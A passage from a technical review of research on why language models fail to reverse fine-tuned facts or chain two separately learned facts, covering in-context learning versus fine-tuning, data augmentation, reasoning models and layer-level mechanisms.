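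Another group of methods changes what the model has to predict, for example by training it to fill gaps using the text on both sides. On a reversal task with names and descriptions, *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% for GLM, which is trained this way, against 0% for Llama. Fine-tuning Llama with a method that lets it use text on both sides raised its score by about 70 points. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) traces the difference to the same one-directional training signal as the derivation does.

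Kitouni and colleagues hid a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, and trained a model to restore them. It recovered 68% of names from birth dates, while left-to-right training recovered none. The gain was much smaller on real Wikipedia passages. Backward accuracy was 7.9%, compared with 4.3% for a left-to-right model of the same size, and forward accuracy fell from 14% to 11%. Predicting any part of a text from any other part is harder than predicting the next token, and backward accuracy kept improving long after forward accuracy had reached its maximum.

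Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, tried to get a model to answer reversed questions without adding reversed text or changing the training objective. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 100 invented marriages, such as "The name of Alice's husband is Bob", and added sentences that seem to carry no information, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". Accuracy on "The wife of Bob is" rose from about zero to about 50%. They theorise that gradient descent favours the simplest weights that fit the data. In this theory, training on forward facts alone produces weights that give all candidate wives equal scores, and the added sentences raise the score of the right one relative to the others.

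However, the method is fragile. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers but 10% for three-token names. Plainer sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work at all. The model also tended to learn a shortcut, answering that the wife of Bob is Bob. The added sentences are also more informative than they look, since they train the model to produce "Alice" after a description of Bob.

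### Whether the failure persists

Newer models still fail at reversed questions when they are trained on facts in one direction and have to answer immediately. Ma and colleagues' near-zero baseline is one example. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a Google model from 2025, on datasets that included Berglund and colleagues' celebrity data. Standard training again gave reversal scores near 0%.

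They then placed a copy of each sentence with some words blanked out before the full sentence, so that the model sometimes had to predict the name with the description already in its context. This raised accuracy to 45.0% on the celebrities and 16.7% on comparisons between nonsense words. When they never blanked out the name, accuracy fell back to 0%. The improvement came from training the model to predict the name from the description, not from a general understanding that facts are reversible.

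Coda-Forno and colleagues also found that the model's internal activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and that a simple classifier could not distinguish such a pair from two unrelated facts. They conclude that the model probably stores the two directions separately, though they acknowledge that their classifier could detect only linear relationships.

These experiments used models with 1 and 4 billion weights, so they don't show how the largest current models behave, especially those that reason in writing before they answer. In principle, such a model could list possible names, recall what it knows about each in the forward direction and pick the one that fits. This would help when the answer is easy to think of, like Tom Cruise, but much less when it is an obscure name that nothing in the question suggests. Retrieving the original document and putting it in the prompt avoids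 this problem.

### People and models on the same task

People also find it harder to recite a memorized sequence backwards, so reversal failures could be a human trait too. Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, gave people and models the same invented ranking of Einstein, Presley, Lincoln, Roosevelt and Kennedy by skill at chess to learn. Learners judged statements about neighbours in the ranking as true or false, and each pair of names always appeared in the same order. The test covered every pair in both orders.

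Of 72 participants, 54 learned the statements well enough to enter the analysis. Their average test accuracy was 90% when the ranking placed Einstein above Presley and 86% when it placed Presley higher, and they did well on reversed statements. Three fine-tuned models of 67 to 70 billion weights averaged 79% and 73% on the same two rankings. The models were correct on every training statement but at chance on the reversed ones. People needed about ten repetitions to pass 90% on the training statements, compared with 35 for the models.

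The comparison favours people somewhat, since it leaves out the quarter of participants who learned poorly. Han and McClelland fine-tuned the models only with low-rank adapters, so full fine-tuning might have given different results. But the participants still generalized in both directions, even though they, like the fine-tuned models, could not look back at the statements during the test.

When the training statements were in the prompt, the same models did better than after fine-tuning but worse than people. The models had particular trouble comparing names that were not neighbours, and writing out their reasoning did not remove the effect of their expectations about Einstein and Presley. Many participants reported that they had worked out the full ranking while learning, without being told to, and they scored about 10 points higher than the others. When Han and McClelland gave Llama 3.1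 70B that ranking as a single line in its prompt, it answered almost perfectly. It also improved when the prompt held only the statements relevant to each question. The model could draw the inferences, but it did not reliably select and organize the statements it needed when the prompt held 50 of them.

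## A data-matched study of reversals, syllogisms and held-out categories

Lampinen and colleagues compared in-context learning with fine-tuning by putting whole training sets in the prompt, rather than the single statement Berglund and colleagues had used, and they tested other inferences besides reversal. In-context learning usually generalized better, but its advantage ranged from almost the full scale on one dataset to almost nothing on part of another, and on some tests a smaller model did better after fine-tuning. The researchers also used in-context learning to improve fine-tuning, by having a model draw inferences from the training set in its prompt and adding them to the training data.

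### Four datasets

The nonsense reversals are 100 comparisons between invented things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Each comparison appears in ten training examples, after a randomly chosen opening such as "Did you know that". In the test, the model chooses between the correct reversal, "glon are less dangerous than femp", and an incorrect one, "glon are more dangerous than femp". The incorrect option contains the same words as the training sentence, so a model that had learned only which words went together would tend to pick it.

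There are 69 nonsense syllogisms, each with two premises about three invented things, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." For this example, the test gives the opening "The relationships between yomp and troff are:" and six possible continuations, which combine "all", "some" and "no" with the two orders of the nouns. The correct continuation is "All troff are yomp".

The celebrity set has 3,600 training examples from Berglund and colleagues' dataset, with some facts stated only name-first and others in both orders. The test is to name a celebrity from a description when the training facts about that celebrity were only name-first. The three wrong options are other celebrities picked at random, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

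The largest structure is a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, based on real ones. Each category has one to six properties of its own and inherits the properties of the categories above it, as eagles inherit the properties of birds. The researchers replaced every noun, adjective and verb with an invented word, so that "dogs are mammals" became "gruds are abmes". This keeps the structure of real knowledge while ensuring that the model can't already know the facts. The facts are spread over 2,200 articles of 4 to 20 sentences, written roughly in the style of Wikipedia. The training set also includes some questions with answers, so that fine-tuning wouldn't damage the model's ability to answer questions.

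The hierarchy has four test splits:

| Test split | What the articles state | What the test asks |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasings | gruds are a type of abmes | the same fact in other words, in the same order |
| Reversals | gruds are a type of abmes | abmes include gruds |
| Syllogisms | gruds are abmes; abmes are rony | gruds are rony |
| Held-out categories | only which larger category a category belongs to | everything that follows from that one fact |

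The wrong options are hard to rule out because each uses a property that is true of something else in the hierarchy. If the right answer is "gruds are rony", a wrong one might be "gruds are zept", because an article says that telk are zept. The model therefore can't pick the right answer just by knowing which words tend to follow "are".

### How the researchers ran the comparison

The main experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. For in-context learning, the researchers joined the training documents into one prompt and told the model to use them to answer the question. For their largest datasets, they included only an eighth of the documents. An eighth of the hierarchy's 2,200 articles would be about 275.

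Fine-tuning ran for 200 to 1,000 steps with 8 or 16 examples per step, for a total of at most 16,000 examples, or about seven passes through the hierarchy's articles. The fine-tuned model may not have fully learned the facts, since Ghosh and colleagues' best results with Llama 3 took several times as many passes, though on a different task. The rephrasing split helps check this. The researchers scored both methods by rank classification.

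### Why fine-tuning scored below chance on celebrities

The model answered nearly all the reversed questions correctly when its prompt contained the whole celebrity dataset. Lampinen gave the figure as 99% in a Stanford talk, according to Recall's online summary, *Distinct Modes of Generalization from Parameters and Context* (2026). The fine-tuned model scored near zero, below the 25% expected from guessing, so training on the celebrities had made it worse at these questions.

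Lampinen and colleagues explain that the fine-tuned model always favoured names that had been targets in training, whatever the description. A target is text that the model has to predict from what comes before it, so in a name-first example the model never has to predict the name from the description. When the facts appear in both orders, half of the examples do require this. Training on these examples can teach the model that those names are likely to follow descriptions in general.

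The small model from the previous section shows how this can happen. Suppose that it trains on a description $d'$ followed by the name $n'$. The score of the same name after a different description $d$ then changes by

$$\Delta s(n' \mid d) = \eta\,(e_{d'}\cdot e_d)\; u_{n'}\cdot(u_{n'} - \bar u).$$

The factor $e_{d'}\cdot e_d$ was close to zero for unrelated names, but descriptions have similar forms, such as "the director of" and "the author of", so for them it can be well above zero. The name $n'$ then becomes more likely after every description. Now take a name $n$ that is never a target after a description. If the output vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, its score changes by

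$$\Delta s(n \mid d) = -\eta\,(e_{d'}\cdot e_d)\; p(n \mid d'),$$

so it falls slightly with each such step. The right answer to every test question is a name of this kind.

This preference is enough to produce a score near zero, by a rough calculation. Suppose there are 30 name-first celebrities and 30 whose names were also targets after descriptions, and the model always ranks the second group higher. It can then be right only if all three wrong options are also name-first celebrities, which happens about 11% of the time. If it guesses among the four names in those cases, its overall score is about 3%. The model could therefore score near zero without having learned anything false about a particular celebrity.

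However, removing the preference would not be enough to make the model reverse the facts. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) used a version of the dataset with 120 celebrities and added training examples that asked for a random name from the set without giving a description, so every name was a target at least some of the time. The fine-tuned model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned to produce the names but not to connect them to the descriptions, and it still failed completely on the reversed questions, even with 16 attempts at each.

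### Smaller differences with nonsense words

On the nonsense reversals, in-context learning also did better than fine-tuning, but by less. The gap may be smaller partly because there are only two options, so a model that knows nothing is still right about half the time. Lampinen and colleagues suggest another reason, that invented words make it harder for the model to use a long prompt, as their test with nonsense celebrity names indicated.

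If this is right, the nonsense datasets underestimate how well in-context learning would work with ordinary words. Fine-tuning might suffer less because the model sees the invented words many times during training and may become familiar with them. The researchers acknowledge that the true gap between in-context learning and ordinary fine-tuning would then be larger than the one they measured.

On the nonsense syllogisms, the fine-tuned model scored above chance, but in-context learning did much better. The researchers think the fine-tuned model may have relied on word associations. After training on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z", a model might find "All X include Z" more likely just because Y links X and Z. That conclusion is valid, but the same association is misleading for most other forms of syllogism. For example, some birds are pets and some pets are dogs, but no birds are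 dogs. A model has to consider the words "all", "some" and "no", and the order of the nouns, to get these cases right.

### Results on the hierarchy

In-context learning did better than fine-tuning overall on the hierarchy. It had some advantage even on rephrased facts, a larger one on reversals and syllogisms, and almost none on held-out categories.

Questions about rephrased facts need no new inference, so the fine-tuned model's errors on them mean that it had either not fully learned the facts or learned them in a way that depended on their wording. Some of its errors on reversals and syllogisms may have the same cause. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap between fine-tuning and in-context learning, because the gap was larger on reversals and syllogisms than on rephrased facts.

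Fine-tuning alone also produced reversals above chance, unlike in Berglund and colleagues' experiments. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that other facts in the hierarchy helped. The invented celebrities in the earlier experiments had no such related facts. For example, if the training set says "birds include eagles" and also that eagles have wings, a model asked whether eagles are a type of bird may connect the two through that shared property. This would be an association rather than a logical reversal, since bats also have wings but aren't birds.

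Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, tested this explanation by training small transformers from scratch on a larger hierarchy with 1,100 entities. Each question had 64 possible answers. In one version, associations such as the one between wings and birds often pointed to the right answer. In another, the researchers took the wrong options from the same branch of the hierarchy as the right one, so they shared many of its associations. The transformers did fairly well on reversals when associations could help, and worse when they were less useful. This supports the idea that the above-chance reversals depended at least partly on association. Because these models were trained from scratch, the experiment doesn't directly show what happened inside the fine-tuned Gemini model.

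Held-out categories remove most of these indirect cues. The only fact in the training set about such a category is that it belongs to a larger one, and the model has to infer the rest from what is true of the larger category. This often requires the same kind of inference as the syllogism split, but in-context learning helped far less, possibly because the model's success on the other syllogisms depended partly on cues from related facts.

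Including only an eighth of the articles could also have contributed. A random eighth leaves out a fact that appears in $m$ articles with a probability of roughly

$$\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^m.$$

The chance that a shortened prompt omits a fact is 87.5% if the fact appears in one article, about 51% if it appears in five, and about 7% if it appears in twenty. The model cannot infer a held-out category's properties without the one fact about that category. If those facts appeared in few articles and the researchers shortened the prompt for this dataset, in-context learning would have scored poorly however well the model could reason. The fine-tuned model trained on all the articles, so the weak result on this split is little evidence of the limits of in-context learning.

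The advantage of in-context learning over fine-tuning depends on the model as well as on the information. When the researchers repeated the hierarchy tests with Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a smaller model, in-context learning did worse than fine-tuning on some splits, including syllogisms. They relate this to earlier evidence that small models make poor use of examples in their prompts. But even a very small model could reverse a single statement in Berglund and colleagues' in-context check, so small models may be able to make the inference but have more trouble finding the relevant facts in a long prompt.

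### Adding the model's inferences to the training data

If a model can draw an inference from facts in its prompt but not after fine-tuning on them, one solution is to write the inference down and train the model on it. Lampinen and colleagues used two kinds of prompt to generate such inferences.

The "local" prompt gives a language model one sentence, two worked examples, and instructions to rephrase the sentence and write other statements that follow from it. In one example, "trillips are taller than zax" leads to "trillips have greater height than zax" and "zax are shorter than trillips". The model is also instructed to use only logic and language, whether or not the things in the sentence exist.

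In the "global" prompt, the researchers give the model the whole training set, followed by one document from it. They ask the model to rephrase that document or work out the consequences of its statements, using the rest of the training set. For example, if the document contains "gruds are abmes" and another contains "abmes are rony", the model can write "gruds are rony". The researchers repeat this for each document, then fine-tune on the original training set plus the generated text. The fine-tuned model answers the test questions without any of the documents in its prompt.

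Augmentation improved fine-tuning on all four datasets. Augmented fine-tuning scored about as high as in-context learning on the celebrity reversals and higher on the nonsense reversals. Augmentation also raised overall performance on the syllogisms. On the hierarchy, it improved accuracy even on rephrased facts, and augmented fine-tuning beat in-context learning in many cases. Flash-8B benefited too, although it had difficulty with the full dataset in its prompt.

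Training on in-context inferences can work better than in-context learning itself. According to Recall's summary of the Stanford talk, Lampinen's explanation is that augmentation gives the model more opportunities to find the right inference. When a question arrives with the dataset in the prompt, the model has one chance to connect the relevant statements. During augmentation, it generates many chains of reasoning, and one successful chain can add the missing conclusion to the training set.

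The inferences all come from the original data, but the researchers influence which ones the model draws. The local prompt demonstrates a reversal, which is also in the test, so the researchers need some idea of what the model will later have to do. The improvement shows that a fine-tuned model can learn an inference once it is made explicit, but not that the model has become better at drawing such inferences from its weights.

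Augmentation also takes more compute. With $D$ documents, the global method needs $D$ prompts that each contain the whole set, so the number of documents to process grows with $D^2$. For the hierarchy, the model would have to process articles about 4.8 million times if every prompt held all 2,200 of them. Storing the keys and values for the shared part of the prompt would avoid most of the repetition, but the model would still have to generate new text for each document. Augmentation is done only once, before deployment.

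The researchers compared the prompts on the hierarchy, along with a version that gives the model a whole document but not the rest of the dataset. All did better than no augmentation. The global prompt generally did best, though the differences were small and no method was best on every split. The main results combine local and global augmentation.

### Why splitting documents helped

The results also depended on how the researchers divided articles into training examples. An article with sentences A, B and C can be kept as one example or split into several. Independent splitting makes each sentence its own example, while cumulative splitting produces A, AB and ABC. Lampinen and colleagues mostly used independent splitting.

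Splitting the articles consistently helped when the researchers had augmented the hierarchy, but without augmentation it sometimes made performance worse. They left the articles whole for the ordinary fine-tuning baseline in their main comparison to make that baseline as strong as possible.

They suggest that splitting prevents a kind of "explaining away". An augmented document may state the same fact several times in different words. The model can then predict much of the second version from the first, so training on the second version does little to store the fact in the model's weights.

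The small model from the previous section can show the size of this effect. If the output vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, a training step raises the score of the correct token $b$ after $a$ by

$$\Delta s(b \mid a) = \eta\,\lVert e_a\rVert^2\,\bigl(1 - p(b \mid a)\bigr).$$

Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.02 when a sentence stands alone. The last factor, one minus that probability, is then 0.98. If an earlier sentence in the same document raises the probability to 0.95, the factor falls to 0.05 and the step is about twenty times smaller. When the sentences are separated, each version of the fact can change the weights more. Lampinen and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but did not measure the updates.

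### A new procedure instead of new facts

The four main datasets test factual knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues also ran a preliminary test of whether a model could learn a procedure from a few examples. They invented an operation that transforms mathematical expressions in a way that resembles differentiation, and called the results "derivatoids". These are the rules for single expressions and for products, where $du$ means the derivatoid of $u$:

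| Expression | Original | Derivatoid |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $b^x$ | $x^b$ |
| Polynomial term | $c\,x^e$ | $(c+e)\,x^{e+2}$ |
| Logarithm | $\log_b(x)$ | $\log_b\log_b(x)$ |
| Trigonometric | sin, cos, tan | meep, morp, moop |
| Product | $u \times v$ | $v \times u + du \times dv$ |

For example, the derivatoid of $\log_{39}(x)\times 64^x$ is

$$64^x \times \log_{39}(x) + \log_{39}\log_{39}(x)\times x^{64}.$$

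The model received only examples, not the rules. The reported results are for products of functions, with some combinations left out of the examples. For instance, the examples might include exponentials multiplied by polynomials and logarithms multiplied by trigonometric functions, and the model would then have to transform an exponential multiplied by a logarithm.

This experiment measured sample efficiency, or how well each method did with a given number of distinct examples, $k$. In-context learning generally did better when $k$ was small, but its performance changed little as $k$ increased, while fine-tuning improved steadily. The result is consistent with the common view that prompting is useful when data are scarce, and it suggests that fine-tuning can match in-context learning given more examples.

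The evidence on fine-tuning is limited, because the researchers trained on only three sets of examples for each value of $k$, compared with 3,000 samples for in-context learning. They chose the fine-tuning learning rates and checkpoints using additional examples that the model did not train on. This would tend to favour fine-tuning, so it is unlikely to explain why in-context learning did better with little data.

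Unexpectedly, the model did about as well on held-out combinations as on new examples of familiar ones. The gap between the two methods here therefore mostly reflects how well the model learns the procedure at all, rather than how well it applies the procedure to new combinations. ROUGE-L also gives partial credit, and the first half of the answer for a product is the original expression with its two factors swapped, so a model could gain some credit without learning any of the rules for individual functions.

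Augmentation was less reliable on this task than on facts. The remarks on the type of expression, which improved fine-tuning on eight examples, helped less on four. A program wrote those remarks, and remarks from a language model did not produce the same benefit, though the researchers had not tuned the prompt for them. Random statements about mathematics and consistent but meaningless labels, such as "Operation A", did not help. The benefit also disappeared when the remark followed the answer. These results therefore don't show that augmentation can teach a procedure the way it can teach missing facts.

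### Repeating the tests on a reasoning model

Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only Gemini models, mostly on nonsense words, and did not test models trained to reason at length before answering. Han and McClelland's later experiments with rankings give some support for the result, because models outside the Gemini family also did better with the statements in the prompt than after fine-tuning. Chaudhry and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to address the question about reasoning.

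The researchers used a simpler hierarchy, with seven categories repeated 50 times under different invented names, but a harder test, in which the model had to write every valid answer to a question instead of ranking a few candidates. The main measure was the F1 score, which is high only if the model lists most of the correct answers and few wrong ones. Ordinary fine-tuning did poorly with or without augmentation. To strengthen both baselines, the researchers added reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. The model could not write out its reasoning in either baseline.

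They then trained another version to reason about facts stored in its weights. They fine-tuned it on the articles, trained it on a small number of reasoning examples from another Gemini model, and then used reinforcement learning on 974 prompts. The reasoning examples showed the model how to recall one fact, use it to recall another, and check possible answers.

Reasoning almost closed the gap with in-context learning on syllogisms. The model could recall that dogs are mammals, then that mammals are warm-blooded, which brought both facts into its context before it answered. Reasoning also did much better than augmentation on reversals that could be solved through other facts, which Chaudhry and colleagues call non-strict reversals. Strict reversals, where no other facts help, remained difficult.

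This distinction helps explain the earlier result on the hierarchy. A model that is poor at reversing facts directly can still average above chance across all reversals, because it can answer some of the questions another way. The follow-up used a different hierarchy, so it doesn't show how many of the original questions were of each kind.

The researchers also tested the models on a second hierarchy with new names and some different properties. The models had trained on its articles, but without augmentation or reinforcement learning. On this hierarchy, the model with augmentation did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, while the reasoning model did about as well as it had on the first. Augmentation had therefore added particular conclusions without teaching the model to draw similar ones from other facts. The researchers think that even on the first hierarchy, augmentation's advantage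 on strict reversals probably came from generated text that exactly matched the test questions.

On the celebrity reversals, the reasoning model did better than ordinary fine-tuning but much worse than in-context learning. It listed names and checked each in the forward direction. When asked who had swum with the mythical Kraken, for example, it went through more than twenty names before it reached Dominic Mullins. Along the way, it described two different people as the author of a series called "Celestial Detective".

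The method can fail if the model never generates the right name or gets the description wrong when it checks. Repeated attempts helped, but accuracy on a single attempt remained low. Checking every possible name is also much less practical with thousands of people than with 120. Reasoning can make up for some of fine-tuning's weaknesses when facts connect in the direction the model learned them, but putting the facts in the prompt still gave the best results for direct reversals.

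## Questions that join two separately learned facts

Suppose that X's spouse is Y and that Y was born in Z. Anyone who knows both facts can answer the question "Where was X's spouse born?" Researchers call this a two-hop question because answering it takes two steps, and they call Y the bridge because it links the two facts without appearing in the question. The syllogisms in Lampinen and colleagues' hierarchy required a similar step. Fine-tuned models can often answer a two-hop question if they write down the bridge first, but they may fail completely if they have to answer immediately, even when they can recall both facts.

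Real facts make it hard to tell whether a model took both steps, a problem that invented facts avoid. Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* A model may answer correctly without working out the year because it has often seen her name near "United States".

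### Separate documents, one document and the prompt

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented 693 chains of a person, a spouse and a city. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on both facts from every chain. Each fact appeared in its own documents, in 30 wordings. For 450 chains, the training data also included the two-hop question, which asks where the person's spouse was born, so the models had examples of the task. Some of the answers gave only the city, and others also named the spouse. They tested the models on the two-hop questions about the other 243 chains, which were not in the training data.

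The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly. They also did well on the new two-hop questions when they could first write that Russ is married to Hay, but scored 0% without written reasoning. Throughout training, the two models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect had about the same loss on the correct city as on a random city from the test set. The first version of the paper was titled *The Two-Hop Curse*, and other researchers still use that name for the failure.

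Accuracy without written reasoning rose above zero when both facts from a chain appeared in the same training document. However, Balesni and colleagues point out that this training lets the model predict "Showing" directly from "Russ", because one follows the other in the same text. The model may therefore have learned to link the person to the city without using the bridge. Accuracy fell when facts from three other chains separated the two sentences, and it dropped to chance with ten other chains, although the loss stayed slightly better than chance.

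Accuracy was also above zero when a model without fine-tuning was given the facts in its prompt. The prompt contained the relevant chain and ten others, in random order. Attention can match "Russ" in the question with the statement about his marriage, find "Hay" there, and match it with the statement about her birthplace. A score above zero is weak evidence of this process, though, because a model that picked a city from the prompt at random would be right one time in eleven. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* that language models tend to guess at random when a prompt contains distracting premises. A small transformer they trained on the task also guessed at first, then suddenly reached 100% accuracy.

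The comparison between prompt and training is not data-matched. The prompt held 22 facts, whereas the fine-tuned models had to learn 1,386.

### When one fact comes from pretraining

Fine-tuned models did better when they had to learn only the first fact. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B facts that linked fictional people to real things, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". They then asked questions about the real things, such as who created Nadia's favorite language. They repeated this with 17 sets of about 20 new facts each.

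The model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without written reasoning, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions, a little under a third of the roughly 64% it would have scored if it had always combined the facts it knew. It could not have memorized the answers, since no text existed about Nadia's tastes. The researchers conclude that language models can join two separately learned facts internally, but not reliably.

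They ruled out differences in the learning rate, the number of epochs and the use of paraphrases as the reason this worked when combining two invented facts failed. Their hypothesis resembles Wang and Sun's first explanation of the reversal curse, that a network represents a person differently as input and as output. To answer the two-hop question directly, the model has to use the internal state that would lead it to write "Hay" as the input for the second fact, and that state may have the wrong form. Writing the name down solves the problem because the model then reads it as an ordinary input token. The hypothesis does not explain why pretrained facts are easier to use.

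Newer models are better at answering directly, at least with real facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, an online post, reports success on questions that require two or three facts. Performance improved when the prompt repeated the problem or included filler tokens. This doesn't show whether the same models could combine two facts learned separately through fine-tuning.

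### Composition after very long training

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained small transformers from scratch to find out whether they could ever learn to combine stored facts. They generated random facts about 2,000 entities, each with 20 relations to others, for a total of 40,000. If $(h, r_1, b)$ means that entity $h$ has relation $r_1$ to entity $b$, the rule the model had to learn was

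$$(h, r_1, b) \wedge (b, r_2, t) \;\Rightarrow\; (h, r_1, r_2, t).$$

The training data included all the single facts. It also included some of the two-hop facts that followed from 95% of them, about 7.2 per single fact in this group. The researchers tested the model on other two-hop facts from the same group (in-distribution) and on two-hop facts from the remaining 5% (out-of-distribution). The model had seen this 5% only as single facts, much like the facts about Russ and Hay.

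After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned over 99% of its training data but scored at most 9.2% on the in-distribution test. With roughly 50 times as much training, its score rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. On the out-of-distribution test, the model showed no sign of generalizing even after 2 million steps.

Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much the model has to store. Let $N$ be the number of single facts in the 95% group and $\varphi$ the number of two-hop training facts per single fact. A model that memorizes everything has to store $(1+\varphi)N$ facts, or $8.2N$ when $\varphi = 7.2$, while one that combines facts needs at most two copies of each single fact, or $2N$. Memorization comes first because it is quicker to learn, but training pressures that favour simpler solutions, such as a penalty on large weights, gradually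 move the model towards combining facts. Raising $\varphi$ sped up this change, but adding more data at the same ratio did not. At $\varphi = 18$, the model scored 96.7% on the in-distribution test before it had finished fitting its training data.

In the comparison task, the single facts gave values such as ages, and the model had to identify which of two entities was younger or older. It again generalized only after long training, but this time it also succeeded with entities whose ages it had seen only as single facts.

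Knowledge in the weights had its clearest advantage on a harder version of the comparison task. The model had to compare entities whose values it had never seen, using their known comparisons with other entities. The small transformer reached 99.3% after long training. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two large models of the time, scored between 11.3% and 37.3% with the facts in their prompts, while guessing would score 33.3%. The lowest scores came from Gemini with written reasoning, partly because it often answered that the facts were insufficient, which counted as wrong. The result shows that having all the information in the prompt is not always enough, but it does not isolate the effect of storing facts in weights, because the small transformer had trained on a very large number of comparisons of exactly this kind.

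### Why the second fact has to be later in the network

The difference between composition and comparison depends on the order in which a transformer uses its layers. When the model answers directly, information passes through the layers once, from first to last. If the model identifies the bridge by layer $\ell_1$ and can look up the second fact only at layer $\ell_2$, composition works only if $\ell_1 < \ell_2$. A model that identifies Hay at layer 20 can't use a fact about her available only at layer 10. Written reasoning avoids this limit because every new token passes through all the layers again.

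Wang and colleagues found this order inside their eight-layer model using causal tracing, which measures how much an internal state affects the answer. They ran the model on a normal question and on one with a token changed, copied one state from the second run into the first, and recorded how often the prediction changed. They also compared states with the model's output vectors to see which entity each state represented. The first five layers computed the bridge, and the last three computed the answer from it.

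Facts that appeared as the second step in training therefore had a copy in the upper layers. Facts in the 5% group never appeared as the second step, so training did not push the model to store a second copy of them. Comparison doesn't require a second copy, because the model can look up both ages at the same time in its lower layers. Sharing weights between layers, which makes the same facts available at both stages, improved out-of-distribution composition. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* supports the idea of two copies with measurements of how much information models can store. Models appear to learn each fact twice to answer directly, but not when they write out their reasoning.

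The first fact needs to be stored in earlier layers than the second, but this order may not be sufficient. If facts were spread evenly across the layers, about half of the pairs would already be in the right order, so Balesni and colleagues would have expected about 50% accuracy, but they found none. They also imposed the order on Llama 3 8B by training only the layers up to the twelfth on the first facts and only layers 12 to 24 on the second. They then trained all layers on two-hop examples, and ran the whole sequence twice. Accuracy on new two-hop questions did not improve, though the loss fell slightly.

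In another experiment, they added a loss that rewarded the model for representing the bridge at layer 10. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, so the experiment is a weaker test of what would happen if the model did identify the bridge early enough. According to the review of earlier work in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), other models often identify the bridge but don't use it in their later layers, so identifying it was not the main obstacle for them.

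### Moving a representation to another layer

In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) call the difference between recalling a fact and reasoning with it the "knowing–using gap". They fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion weights on facts from biomedical and academic databases. Before fine-tuning, the models could recall at most about 6% of these facts. A "chaining" question might require the model to combine a fact about a gene's expression in embryos with a fact about which drug targets that gene.

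After fine-tuning, the models recalled more than 97% of the facts but answered only 4.6% to 18.2% of the chaining questions correctly. They scored 77% to 98% on "intersection" questions, such as which protein carries both of two drugs. The answer to an intersection question is also the answer the model learned for each separate fact, so the model can get it right without using one fact to find another. The models learned the facts faster with full fine-tuning than with low-rank adapters, but full fine-tuning did not consistently improve reasoning with those facts.

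To study the failures, Dai and colleagues needed a method that could start from a wrong answer. Causal tracing normally starts from a right one and looks for the states that produce it. Patchscopes, another method, copies a state into a separate prompt that leads the model to put the state's content into words. This can reveal what information a state contains, but not whether the model can reason with it. Dai and colleagues' method, self-patching, instead copies the state of an entity's name from layer $\ell_{\text{src}}$ to layer $\ell_{\text{tgt}}$ in the same question:

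$$h^{\ell_{\text{tgt}}} \leftarrow h^{\ell_{\text{src}}}.$$

The rest of the network then runs as usual. The entity is the one named in the question, not the bridge. The researchers tried every pair of layers and recorded which pairs led to the correct answer.

Dai and colleagues followed two facts through training. No move helped before the model had memorized the fact. Once it had, certain moves produced the right answer although the model still failed on its own, and more moves worked as training continued. The model eventually needed no move for one fact, but progress on the other stopped before that point. They attribute this stop to the loss, which becomes too small to change the weights much once the model can recall the fact.

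These are the chaining scores on the biomedical facts for the three Qwen 2.5 models:

| Model size | No change | Written reasoning | State from an unrelated fact | Own state moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 7.8% | 13.2% | 15.0% | 44.0% |
| 3 billion | 11.4% | 28.8% | 18.4% | 54.2% |
| 7 billion | 12.4% | 39.0% | 19.4% | 50.4% |

Written reasoning helped less here than in Balesni and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason is that they trained their models on examples of such reasoning. When they left those examples out, accuracy with written reasoning dropped sharply.

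Dai and colleagues attribute the gap to what they call knowledge–circuit misalignment, in which fine-tuning stores new facts in early or late layers while the circuits for multi-step reasoning are in the middle layers. Consistent with this, the most successful moves were from early or late layers to middle ones.

They then built this idea into fine-tuning. Their method, layer-wise representation self-distillation, adds a loss that pulls the state of the entity's name at a middle layer towards its state at a later layer. For each of the name's tokens, the added loss is

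$$\frac{\lVert h^{\ell_{\text{tgt}}} - h^{\ell_{\text{src}}}\rVert^2}{\lVert h^{\ell_{\text{src}}}\rVert^2},$$

where $\ell_{\text{tgt}}$ is halfway through the network and $\ell_{\text{src}}$ three quarters of the way. The program treats the later state as fixed, so only the middle state moves. The training data contain only single facts, and nobody has to move any states when the model answers. Chaining accuracy nearly doubled in two Qwen models and rose by about 20% in relative terms in two Llama models, with no loss of recall.

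### Whether storage location explains the failure

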